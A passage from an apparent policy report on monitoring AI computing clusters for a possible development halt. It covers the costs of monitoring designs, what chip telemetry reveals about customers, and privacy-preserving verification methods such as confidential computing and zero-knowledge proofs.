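This calculation is conservative because a run of 10^24 operations is not especially large. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many, so a cluster that just passed the limit would not necessarily have produced anything dangerous. The calculation is also optimistic, because even at Barnett's low figure for algorithmic progress, a peacetime threshold of 1,170 chips would have to fall to 130 within two years.

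Governments could also vary the duties with size instead of setting a single threshold. The Trump administration was considering this for exports in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. Shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through a simplified process, larger ones would have needed approval in advance, and orders of 200,000 or more could have led to on-site inspections. Under a similar monitoring system, if the university only had to file an inventory that took 20 hours a year to prepare, it would pay about $2,000, or 0.1% of the value of its computing.

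### Cheaper designs for ordinary times

Much of the high bill is for checks that run constantly. A government could put off some of these checks until it ordered a halt, but it would give up speed, coverage or both.

In one design, the operator keeps the logs of its jobs and seals them by giving the authority their hashes. Nobody reads the logs unless something triggers an investigation, such as a whistleblower's report or a halt order. Export-control proposals take a similar approach to chip location. The CAIS Action Fund stresses that under the Chip Security Act, companies, not the government, would prove that their chips were in authorized places. Sealed logs would avoid most of the recomputation and the time spent answering false alarms, but the operator would still need the storage. Keeping only the last 30 days of output would cut the cost of hard drives for 100,000 chips to about €1.9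 million, but the authority would not see how a months-long training run began.

The authority would be less prepared for a halt because it would learn nothing before the trigger. If it then took three days to obtain and read the logs, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform more than 2 × 10^24 operations in that time. The logs might also be incomplete or unreadable. Opening a few at random every year would reveal such problems in time to fix them, but would sacrifice some privacy.

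Another option is to install the equipment and leave it off. Scher and colleagues suggest fitting tamper-proof cameras and devices that limit the flow of data before the agreement begins, so that inspectors only have to verify the equipment when they arrive. This avoids installation work in the critical first days of a halt and most of the running costs, but the operator still has to buy the equipment and interrupt its work to install it. At $3 per chip-hour, taking 100,000 chips offline for a day would cost $7.2 million.

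It would be cheaper to install the equipment while a data center is under construction, but only if the work doesn't delay the opening. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, built a financial model of data centers and found that their returns depend more on how quickly they start running than on energy prices or taxes. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data center in the United States over $500 million during its lifetime. If the loss is proportional, a one-month delay would cost about $42 million. An operator might accept a much larger monthly bill for monitoring in return for a firm promise that inspectors couldn't delay its opening.

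A power meter left dormant until a halt began would produce a burst of false alarms, because officials would have no record of what the site's harmless work looks like. Turning the meter on for one week each quarter would provide that record and show that the meter works, while keeping it off for more than 90% of the year. Location checks would still have to run all the time.

Random audits save the most money. If an audit takes 80 hours of inspectors' time at $100 an hour and each site has a 10% chance of a visit each year, the average annual cost is $800 per site, compared with $876,000 for keeping an inspector there at all times. But an illegal run that lasted three months would have only a 2.5% chance of overlapping with a one-day visit. If the inspectors could also examine a year of sealed logs, the chance of catching it would rise to as much as 10%, so random audits and sealed logs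 work much better together. Even then, cheating would be worthwhile on average unless the penalty were at least ten times what the operator hoped to gain.

Audits are also a poor way to track chips' locations. Tavenner reports that CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios for finding diverted chips, and that inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings did. For a halt, the main weakness of audits is coverage. At a rate of 10% a year, most sites would go several years without a visit, and a chip list based on those visits would be badly out of date when officials needed it.

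A reasonable mix for the largest operators might be continuous location checks, sealed logs and equipment that lies dormant except for a few weeks a year. This would give a government a current list of sites and a way to investigate them, but the government would still need days to find out what each site had been doing. That is too long to rely on monitoring alone for clusters of 10,000 chips or more, so the government would probably have to order those clusters to stop training first and examine their records afterwards.

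### Who pays

Operators would presumably try to pass the cost on to their customers. To recover it, the 100,000-chip operator would have to raise its price by about 12 cents per chip-hour in the high case and by less than half a cent in the low case. Customers have recently accepted much larger increases than these. H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

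It is less certain that operators could pass the cost on to customers immediately. When chips are scarce, rents depend on what customers will pay, and most providers already charge as much as they can. A new cost would then come mainly out of providers' profits, and customers with fixed-price contracts would be protected until their contracts expired. Over several years, lower profits would mean slightly fewer data centers and higher rents, so customers would eventually pay part of the cost. Lost capacity would affect rents sooner, because it takes computing off the market at once.

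Small operators are less able to pass on the costs. The neocloud competes with larger providers that have lower costs per chip. The university has no customers to charge, so its researchers would have a smaller computing budget.

Public funding could move the fixed costs of monitoring away from the operators least able to bear them, though it would not make monitoring cheaper overall. In the example above, about 5,000 clusters have between 100 and 1,000 chips, and paying $50,000 a year for each would cost a government about $250 million a year. There is also a good argument in principle for public funding, since the whole public would benefit from being able to halt dangerous AI development, while a university physics department gains nothing from proving that it runs only physics simulations.

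Paying small owners to register could also improve coverage by giving them a reason to come forward. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips outright, or let owners keep them in monitored facilities in return for benefits such as subsidized electricity. They expect these programs to be most useful for clusters of around 100 chips or fewer, which satellites and power records are unlikely to reveal. However, relying on annual budgets puts readiness at risk. A program for an event that may never happen is easy to cut, and equipment that nobody maintains may not work when a halt begins.

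Sharing a building would help small operators more than a subsidy would. If the university moved its 64 chips into a monitored facility with 10,000, its share of a $1 million fixed cost would fall to $6,400. Even with the other assumptions kept high, its total bill would be about $72,000 a year, or 4.3% of the value of its computing instead of 63%. It would have to pay for the move and the space, and its researchers could no longer fix servers in their own building. Under MIRI's draft, clusters below 1,000 chips would have to move into shared facilities once the halt began.

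## What would monitoring reveal about customers?

Monitoring creates records about the people and companies that use AI chips, most of whom would have no say in how the monitoring works. These records could compromise personal privacy, which keeps strangers from learning about someone's illnesses or debts, and commercial confidentiality, which protects business secrets such as when a company will finish its next model.

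A business secret usually loses its value with time, since a training run is no longer secret once the model is on sale, but a medical record can embarrass someone for life. A company can also negotiate what it discloses or take its business elsewhere, while a patient whose scan is in a training set probably doesn't know that the data center exists. Military and intelligence agencies also have national security to protect, and may object to records that nobody else would mind.

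| Level | What the record shows directly | What someone could infer | Who would mind most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Location | Which chips are in which region or building | How fast an owner is expanding, and where | Military and intelligence agencies |
| 2. Users | Customers' names, owners and stated purposes | New projects, clients and investors | Companies with unannounced projects; individuals, if the threshold is low |
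| 3. Telemetry | How hard each chip works, and its power, memory and traffic | When a training run started and ended, and how big it was | AI developers |
| 4. Workload verification | Code, data, weights or prompts, if an inspector opens the records | Almost anything about the job | AI developers, and anyone whose data the job used |

### Locations and names

A location ping reveals the least about customers. Scher and Thiergart see it as an advantage that the method needs no physical access to the chips and may reveal only their general location. Learning that 5,000 chips sold to Malaysia are still there tells an official very little about their owner.

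The registry behind the pings is more revealing. Scher and Thiergart would have operators register which chips they own and where they keep them, and update the entry when a chip changes owner. A competitor with a copy of the registry could see how quickly a company was expanding and in which countries, perhaps months before any announcement.

Disclosing even the region where a military keeps its chips can reveal too much. A few thousand new chips near a naval base might point to a secret program, and an exact address could help an enemy target the site in a war. Governments would probably exempt their own sites from domestic monitoring, which would leave gaps in the list that officials need for a halt.

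Customer records show who uses the chips and what they plan to do with them. Suppose a drug company rents 2,000 H100s and states that it will use them to design obesity drugs. The provider has to know how many chips to supply, but anyone who reads the stated purpose also learns about a research program. Under the November export rule, a data center may have to pass some information about its customers to its chip suppliers, who may also supply those customers' competitors. Ownership records can reveal a startup's investors before it wants to name them.

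### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence, the tool that Nvidia plans to require of neoclouds outside the United States, is a real example of telemetry. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data that the program on the operator's servers collects, with a reason for each item. The last column below adds an assessment, not from Nvidia, of what an outsider could learn.

| Type of data | Examples | What an outsider could learn |
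|---|---|---|
| Identity of the machine | Host name, public and private internet addresses, serial numbers of chips and disks | The size of the fleet, its rough location and which machines belong together |
| Software | Versions of the operating system, drivers and firmware | Which machines have known security flaws |
| Activity | How often the tensor cores, the units that do most AI arithmetic, are busy with each number format | Whether the chips are running AI or scientific simulations |
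| Memory | Amount used and free on each chip | A rough limit on the size of the model |
| Traffic | Bytes each chip exchanges with its server and with nearby chips | Which chips are working together |
| Power and heat | Power draw, total energy and temperature | When heavy work starts and stops, and what the electricity costs |
| Faults | Memory errors, failing links, overheating | How reliable the cluster is |

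The program's README (Nvidia, 2026) also lists network usage and containers, the packages in which operators run their software. Neither list includes code, training data, model weights or users' prompts. Nvidia states in its launch post that the program collects only machine telemetry and state data, and that anyone can check this in the published source code.

By default, each machine sends its readings every minute to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* page. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, so the service would accumulate about 525,600 sets of readings for each machine. To see them, a user logs in to an Nvidia account and selects a team for which the operator's administrator has enabled the tool; other Nvidia customers do not get access.

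Nvidia does not specify in the guide which of its employees can see the data. Jacobs writes that the company can see whether its chips appear in regions where they are not permitted, which implies that it can access at least the location data. Nvidia also plans to collect anonymous signals about faults from all its users to predict failures.

Nvidia is an awkward choice to hold this information. It sells chips to companies that compete with each other, and it has its own cloud with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. A customer whose chips are busy 98% of the time probably needs more of them, and a seller who knows this can hold out for a higher price. Customers could reasonably want to limit Nvidia's access even if it has never used the data this way.

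Operators have some control over the telemetry, which Nvidia described as "customer managed and customizable" when it first announced the software. An operator can reduce the readings to one set a day, turn off whole categories, or save the data to local files instead of sending it. Nvidia's *Usage* page also explains how to withdraw a machine from the service, which stops it from sending data.

But whoever runs the machine controls these settings, and that is often the cloud provider rather than the tenant whose jobs produce the readings. It is also unclear whether neoclouds required to use the tool could still turn off the activity readings, which a location check would not need.

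### What a rival could learn from usage data

Suppose a rival developer got a year of readings from a cluster of 20,000 H100s. One day in March, the tensor cores on every chip become busy within the same few minutes. They stay busy for 80 days, then all stop together. This was almost certainly one large training run. If the chips worked at 40% of full speed, the rival can estimate its size:

20,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 6.9 million seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10^25 operations

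The estimate is rough because a busy tensor core isn't always working at full speed, but even an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two would distinguish a new flagship model from a minor update. The end date would help the rival guess when the model will go on sale, and short interruptions with errors would show how often the run crashed. On a cluster that serves users, the daily rise and fall in activity would show whether a product was becoming more popular, which investors would also like to know.

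Readings taken once a minute are too infrequent to show the rhythm of individual training steps, but Fleet Intelligence can send data as often as once a second. Rahman and Tajdari could usually tell training from other work using readings taken at that rate. They did not use Fleet Intelligence, but it collects much of the same information they used.

More detailed measurements can also reveal a model's design. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) studied changes in the power draw and temperature of GPUs running transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. They identified the model's family with more than 89% accuracy on average, and its design settings with 100% accuracy, even when other programs were running. They then used this information to attack the models, with an average success rate above 93%, and needed no physical access to the chips for either step.

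Customers who share a GPU may be able to learn about each other too. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a review of such leaks, describes how a chip that switches between two customers' jobs can leave traces of the types and order of layers in a model. The methods for reading these traces compare measurements with known examples, so they would probably reveal less about a secret design unlike any existing one. They also don't recover the weights that someone would need to run the model.

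A meter on the whole building exposes some customers much more than others. Kimpson and colleagues model the AI power draw of a data center as

P(t) = P_main(t) + the sum of the power drawn by smaller jobs

where P_main is the power draw of the largest training run at time *t*. A small customer's job gets lost in the total, while the largest run stands out. From a privacy standpoint, this is a good feature for a halt, because the meter mostly exposes the developers that the halt would target.

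Some of this information may already be available without a monitoring law. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an observer can measure power draw without the operator's cooperation, although their probe had to be next to the GPU's power cables. An electricity supplier might notice broader differences, such as those between training and answering users. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training servers tended to reach peak power together, so operators could plan for only about 3% less power than the servers' combined peaks. For servers answering users, the figure was 21%.

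Usage data also becomes less sensitive with age. The same paper lists a public dataset from the Shanghai AI Lab with records of 880,000 jobs run from March to August 2023, including jobs that trained and served language models. A company that would not share live readings might not object to releasing them two years later.

### Why recomputation is the most intrusive method

To repeat part of a training run, an inspector's cluster needs the same inputs as the original run. Scher and Thiergart describe a record that contains the training data, the settings, saved copies of the weights and everything else needed to replicate the run. An inspector with this record could check practically any property of the training, which is why the method is both so useful and so intrusive.

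Leaked code or weights would do far more harm than leaked telemetry. A rival could learn from utilization data that a developer has trained a large model, but with the weights it could run that model without paying for the training. Scher and Thiergart warn that code and weights could one day be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. In principle, the cluster that repeats the work could report only whether the results match, but they expect the necessary security to be difficult to achieve in practice.

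Cameras and location signals need no access to code. Scher and Thiergart would point the cameras at the chips. The footage might show employees or the layout of the equipment, but nobody could copy a model from it. A location signal reveals even less, since it doesn't require an outsider in the building. Limits on the connections between groups of chips also protect code, because inspectors check the cables and network equipment instead of the jobs running on the chips.

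Telemetry's effect on customer privacy falls somewhere in between. To make it harder for an operator to disguise training, Scher and Thiergart would let an inspector look at the code for a few approved jobs while recording their power draw and network activity. After that, the inspector would need only the readings, unless those readings changed significantly or the operator started running different jobs.

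This gives outsiders much less access than recomputation does, but they would still see some code and couldn't forget it afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a neutral party, such as inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with their home country.

### When personal data are involved

Monitoring locations and telemetry rarely involves personal data. The internet addresses that Fleet Intelligence collects belong to servers, not to the people who use the chatbots running on them. Even recomputation doesn't always expose personal data. A weather center could hand over all its code and data without revealing anything about a person, and a chip designer's simulations contain only business secrets.

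If a hospital trains a model on patients' scans, or a bank trains one on customers' transactions, an inspector who repeats part of the training might need the original records. Removing the names would help, but a detailed medical or financial history can sometimes identify a person without a name.

Served models are a larger problem because so many people use them. Users tell chatbots about symptoms, marriages and legal trouble, and verifying that a cluster really served a model may mean storing their prompts and the model's answers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this could raise confidentiality concerns but see several ways to reduce them.

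Even a small sample could contain a huge number of conversations. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip cluster, checking 0.1% of a month's records meant checking 900, each covering one hour on an eight-chip server. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, one record contains 57.6 million tokens. At 500 tokens per answer, that is about 115,000 answers per record and over 100 million across all 900. The checks might be automatic, with no human reading the text, but a thief who broke into the checking cluster could read it. If each record covered a shorter period, the sample would contain fewer answers.

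Network monitoring can reveal something about prompts even if nobody decrypts them. Chatbots usually send their answers a little at a time, and an eavesdropper can see the size and timing of each encrypted packet. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that software can use these patterns to infer whether a conversation is about a chosen sensitive topic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) covers 60,000 exchanges between users and models and tests whether an observer can identify the model and the general category of the prompt. It also cites earlier work that inferred characteristics of users from their traffic over time.

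These methods would not work on data from Fleet Intelligence, which counts total traffic but doesn't record individual packets. But the network taps proposed for workload verification would copy every packet. An authority that received only hashes could not analyze conversations, but anyone with direct access to the taps might be able to.

### Identity checks and ordinary cloud users

Monitoring affects individuals most obviously when they rent computing themselves. In *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), a letter to the Commerce Department, the advocacy group Consumer Choice Center argued on privacy grounds against the first American proposal for cloud KYC checks. The group objected that, because the proposal covered even free trials, it would include people who rent a server to store their own documents and photos or to run a private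 network connection. Many of them would be Americans, although the proposal was aimed at foreigners.

The group's other main worry was theft. It expected thousands of providers to keep customers' names, addresses, credit card numbers, phone numbers and internet addresses for years, which would attract hackers. It saw little benefit, since police can already get such records with a warrant.

This is a strong objection to that proposal. Many providers already hold card numbers and email addresses for billing, so some of the risk exists anyway, but a legal duty to verify identities and keep the records would add to it. A small hosting company may also be much worse than a bank at protecting passports. And a halt on frontier AI is no reason to collect any of this from a customer who rents a $10 server to store photos.

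The usual reply is that a rule for large AI clusters would exempt nearly all individuals. The threshold in the November rule is 758 H100s, which cost about $55,000 a day to rent at $3 per chip-hour. Providers know from billing how many chips each account uses, so they would not have to ask anyone below the threshold for identification. The few individuals in the records would mostly be company owners and the people who sign contracts.

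Scher and Thiergart would also exclude people with personal computers to reduce the compliance burden. They doubt that monitoring could exclude sites with hundreds or low thousands of chips. Most customers with that many chips are companies, universities or government agencies, so lowering the threshold to 100 chips would expose more of their business secrets but affect few private individuals.

| Chips rented at once | Cost for one day at $3 per chip-hour | Likely customers just above the threshold |
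|---|---|---|
| 758 | $54,576 | AI companies and large research organizations |
| 100 | $7,200 | Startups and university research groups |
| 16 | $1,152 | Small research teams and some individuals |
| 8 | $576 | Students, hobbyists and independent researchers |

The reply to the privacy objection fails at around 16 chips. A student could rent that many for five hours for $240, and a rule covering every such rental would require identifying the student. The privacy objection would therefore be much stronger if a cloud rule copied the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

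A threshold based on total computing would affect fewer people who rent many chips briefly. At 40% of full speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours and costs $2.1 million, far beyond nearly any individual's budget. But a run of 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft treaty would begin monitoring, costs about $21,000, which a doctoral student with a grant could afford.

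If the threshold had to fall as algorithms improved, it would drop from 758 chips to 16 in about three and a half years at Barnett's low estimate of the rate of improvement, and in less than a year at his high estimate. A promise that KYC checks will never affect ordinary people is therefore credible only if the law sets a minimum for the threshold, which a government preparing for a halt might later regret.

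High thresholds also don't protect the privacy of people whose data other companies process. The largest clusters run the most popular chatbots, so a rule that exempted every hobbyist could still cover the prompts of hundreds of millions of users if it included workload verification.

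## Can workloads be checked without exposing customers' data?

Small workloads can mostly be checked without exposing customers' data, but methods that hide more of the data tend to cost more or give weaker evidence. A regulator could receive only fingerprints of the data, have a sealed facility do the checking, rely on a report from the chip, or accept a mathematical proof in place of the data.

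Suppose a hospital rents one chip in a large monitored data center to fine-tune a language model with 13 billion weights on 10,000 discharge letters, so that the model can draft new ones. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. If, for simplicity, each training step uses one letter and takes a quarter of a second, the job takes about 40 minutes and costs about $2 at $3 per chip-hour. The regulator wants to know that the chip did this job and was not contributing to a forbidden training run, but it has no interest in the letters.

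### Commitments

The data center hashes the data for each step and sends the regulator only hashes, as in the gateway design described earlier. A Merkle tree lets the data center reveal one step's data without revealing the others'. For 10,000 steps, the data center hashes the 10,000 hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. The regulator keeps the root. To reveal one step, the data center hands over that step's data and about 14 other hashes, which are enough to recalculate the root.

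A hash does not fully hide data that someone can guess. If the letters follow a template, a regulator who suspects a patient has a certain disease could hash the likely versions of the letter and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

The main loss of privacy comes from sampling. For a 95% chance of catching a false step when 10% of the steps are false, the regulator has to open 29 of them and see 29 patients' letters. If only 1% are false, it has to open about 300. But a regulator preparing for a halt has little reason to look this closely at such a small job, because one chip could contribute almost nothing to a frontier model in 40 minutes, even if the hospital lied about the whole job.

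Commitments take very little computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tests them on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Committing to everything the model calculated took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full cryptographic proof. However, the check reveals a few of the model's weights and internal values. The check also gives weaker assurance than a full proof because it assumes that a different model would have produced noticeably different values.

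### Recomputation in a sealed facility

A sealed facility would prevent the regulator's staff from seeing even the sampled letters. The data center would encrypt the letters, weights and program for the 29 chosen steps and send them to the facility. The facility would recompute the steps, release only a pass or fail for each one, and erase the data.

The regulator learns 29 yes-or-no answers. Even these could reveal private information if the regulator alone wrote the test, because it could make the test fail whenever a letter mentioned a particular patient, so both sides would have to agree on the test program in advance.

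Customers' data is harder to keep private when a check fails. If one accurate step in 1,000 failed to match, 29 checks would produce at least one false failure about 3% of the time, and 300 checks about 26% of the time. Someone would have to find out why the step failed, which might mean reading customer data such as a letter.

Making training exactly repeatable would avoid most false failures, but it slows down every job, including those that nobody checks. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s. At that rate, an operator that used 100,000 chips only for training would lose computing time worth about $42 million to $215 million a year.

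Repeating 29 of the hospital's steps would take about seven seconds of computing. The main expense would be the facility, which has no price yet. The hospital must trust it not to leak the letters, and the regulator must trust that nobody can fake a passing result. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" between rival states. Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Trust should be easier to establish within one country, where hospitals already trust outside laboratories with patients' samples.

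### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while the chips are working on them, so that even the data center's staff cannot read them. It also produces evidence about the software:

1. The server's processor and GPU start in a protected mode, and the hardware hashes the software that they load.
2. They sign a report containing that hash, using keys that can be traced to their manufacturers. This is called attestation.
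3. The hospital checks the signatures and confirms that the hash belongs to the program it approved. Only then does it release the key that decrypts the letters.
4. The regulator checks the same report.

The regulator learns which program the chips loaded but doesn't see any letters. The hash is useful only if someone the regulator trusts has examined the program, but one examination could cover thousands of customers who use the same software. The report describes the software only at launch, so the program would need to keep a protected log to show how long it ran and how much it computed.

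*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs run with and without confidential computing on a server with eight B200 GPUs.

| Job | Model | B200s used | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, well configured | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Serving, well configured | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 8 | About 3% |
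| Serving, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion weights | 1 | 34–39% |
| Training | Two in-house models, 41 and 43 billion weights | 8 | 10–13% |

Nearly all of the slowdown came from communication. Each instruction to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer to send, and the chips had to encrypt everything they sent each other. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found that data transfer was an important source of delay. Better software removed almost all of the slowdown on a single chip, so operators without specialist engineers could face a much larger slowdown for the same privacy.

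Protecting customers' data would be expensive for a large operator even if the system were well configured. If an operator with 100,000 chips only served models, a 1% to 3% slowdown would cost it $26 million to $79 million a year. If it only trained models, a 10% to 13% slowdown would cost $263 million to $342 million a year, more than twice the $104 million estimated earlier for the most expensive monitoring system. However, not every job needs protection, and the slowdown would not be an added cost of monitoring for customers that already pay to keep their data from their cloud provider.

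Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. They did not test whether the protection resists attack, and they used only one server, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

Confidential computing can interfere with other kinds of monitoring. Its protected mode disables detailed profiling tools and restricts precise timers, because both could leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid could still read basic telemetry (power draw and utilization) in this mode.

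### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its private data. The data center commits to the letters and weights, then expresses the training step as a huge set of equations. The regulator tests random combinations of the equations, and the data center answers in a form that hides the individual numbers. If any equation is false, the answers will almost certainly fail the test.

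Many of these systems use a method called sumcheck, which checks a claim about a sum of 2^*n* terms in *n* short rounds. Each round halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The regulator does little work, but the data center has to process every term.

A proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on a single chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. Proofs also require exact arithmetic, while AI chips get much of their speed from approximate arithmetic.

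Researchers have built several such systems, which prove different things. VeriLoRA, which Xia and colleagues review, and the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) prove that a fine-tuning step was carried out correctly. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs on a test. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a model produced a given answer, and describes FlashProve, a similar system from the AI developer Anthropic.

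| System | What it proves | Model size (weights) | Hardware | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA, reported by Xia and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | One A100 | 122–249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | Two to four GPUs | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A test result on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion; 13 billion | One A100 | 41–59 seconds; 131 seconds |
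| Solberg | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve, reported by Solberg | By default, one token of an answer | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | One H100 | About 111 tokens of text processed per second |

Proving a step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At 249 seconds per step, proving all 10,000 of the hospital's steps would occupy one A100 for 29 days and cost about $2,100 at $3 per hour. Proving a random sample of 29 steps would take two hours and cost $6. At the speeds in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, proving all 10,000 steps would take two to four days. The final proof in that paper is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in less than a fifth of a second.

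Liang and colleagues have the developer prove the finished model's test score instead of proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't adjust the model to pass. The reported proving times are sums of separate benchmarks of the main operations, not measurements of a complete proof. The method also doesn't establish how much computing went into the model, so it could not show that a training run stayed below a limit.

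### Are proofs practical at frontier scale?

Proving what a training run did without exposing customers' data would take too much computation to be practical. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million H100-hours at 40% of full speed. If proving it took 1,000 times as long, as with VeriLoRA, the proof would need 6.9 billion chip-hours and cost about $21 billion. This estimate is optimistic because LoRA leaves most of the model fixed and VeriLoRA has been tested only on much smaller models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate of about 500,000 times for training. At that rate, the proof would occupy 13 million H100s, the world total assumed in an earlier example, for about 30 years.

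Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that sampling could make the cost manageable. The developer would commit to its calculations throughout the run but prove only small parts that an auditor picks at random. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, and that a working demonstration would take about three years. Most of that increase comes from making the training exactly repeatable, and the estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. The design still has 13 open problems. It also does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Both are now common in frontier AI development.

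Proofs of served answers are much closer to practical use. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and the proof costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, so a verifier who collected about 20,000 proofs could reconstruct the model's weights, and anyone checking a batch of requests could learn the prompts in it. FlashProve does hide the weights, and it does so for a much larger model.

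Proving only part of the computation behind each answer also saves time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for randomly chosen layers of a model, and its largest test was a single run of a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

Proofs can also make the model slightly worse. To use Sable, an operator has to serve a version of the model that computes only with whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version was 8.3% worse on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Customers would get this lower quality on every answer, including those that nobody proved.

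### What the regulator would see

The table assumes that the regulator checks 29 of the hospital's steps, except under confidential computing, where one report covers the whole job.

| Approach | What the regulator sees | What the two sides must trust | Extra computing cost for the hospital's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Hashes, then 29 letters | The regulator's staff not to misuse the letters | Close to zero |
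| Sealed recomputation | 29 passes or fails | The facility and its test program | Less than one cent, plus a share of a facility with no known price |
| Confidential computing | A signed report naming the program | The makers of the processor and GPU | At most about 30 cents |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 29 proofs that the steps followed the declared program | The cryptography and the software that checks the proofs | About $6, or $2,100 to prove every step |

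The estimate for confidential computing uses the 13% slowdown for training on eight chips. The slowdown would probably be smaller here, because a single chip has no traffic with other GPUs to encrypt.

All four approaches check only declared jobs, so the regulator would still need compute accounting for the rest of the cluster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine their proofs with network taps, because a developer could otherwise prove invented calculations while its chips did something else.

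### What stays exposed

Under every approach, the regulator learns that a job existed, roughly how big it was and when it ran. Sending the regulator the hashes only once a month would hide the exact day, but it would then take longer to notice a forbidden run. The data center could hide a job's size by adding dummy work, but that would waste computing power.

A proof could in principle show that a job stayed below a limit without revealing its exact size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose continuous proofs of this kind for training runs. But a power meter could still reveal when a very large run began and ended.

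Revealing how much computing a customer used, and when, matters much less to a hospital than to an AI developer. Few people would learn anything useful from knowing that a hospital used one chip for 40 minutes. The size and timing of a frontier developer's training run may be valuable secrets, and they are also what the regulator most needs to know for a halt. Better cryptography can protect the hospital's patients almost completely, but it can't hide everything the developer wants to keep secret.

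Opening a sample also exposes its contents, at least to the person or system that checks it. Confidential computing and proofs reduce the need to open samples, but an investigator might still ask for the original data after a failed check.

Keeping data for later checks also gives thieves more time to steal it. Without monitoring, the hospital could delete its letters from the rented server after 40 minutes. If the regulator had up to a year to ask to open a step, someone would have to store the letters for that year. Confidential computing and proofs avoid this storage if the regulator accepts the report or proof as soon as the job ends.

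### Trusting the chip's maker

Confidential computing depends on trusting the chip's makers, which in Asad and Grunseid's setup are Intel and Nvidia. Either company, or a government that could compel it, might be able to sign a false report or build in a hidden way to read the data. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also forge reports. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

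An American hospital and an American regulator might reasonably accept these risks, since both probably rely on Intel or Nvidia already, but China would have little reason to trust an American company's word about what American data centers were running.

Inspecting the chips would help only a little. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single inspection method good enough against a highly capable attacker. Baker and colleagues recommend open chip designs that experts from all sides can examine. Such designs could eventually solve much of the problem, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years.

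Zero-knowledge proofs already avoid part of the problem. Anyone can check a proof on their own computer, and a corrupt chip cannot make a false proof pass, so the regulator doesn't have to trust the chip's maker. The hospital still does, because the chip has to read the letters to produce the proof and could leak them.

Commitments can also avoid the problem, because the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. But someone still has to supply the chips for the sealed facility that checks the samples.

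Another option is to have several providers repeat the same job and compare their results. Xia and colleagues point out that this requires only one provider to be honest. But it would also give the hospital's letters to all of them.

### The price of privacy

In one hour of chip time, a regulator could recompute all 10,000 of the hospital's steps with time left over, or obtain proofs of only 14. If 10% of the steps were false, those 14 proofs would have a 77% chance of covering at least one false step, while full recomputation would find them all. Proving all 10,000 steps would give the same certainty as recomputing them, but the computing would cost about 1,000 times as much.

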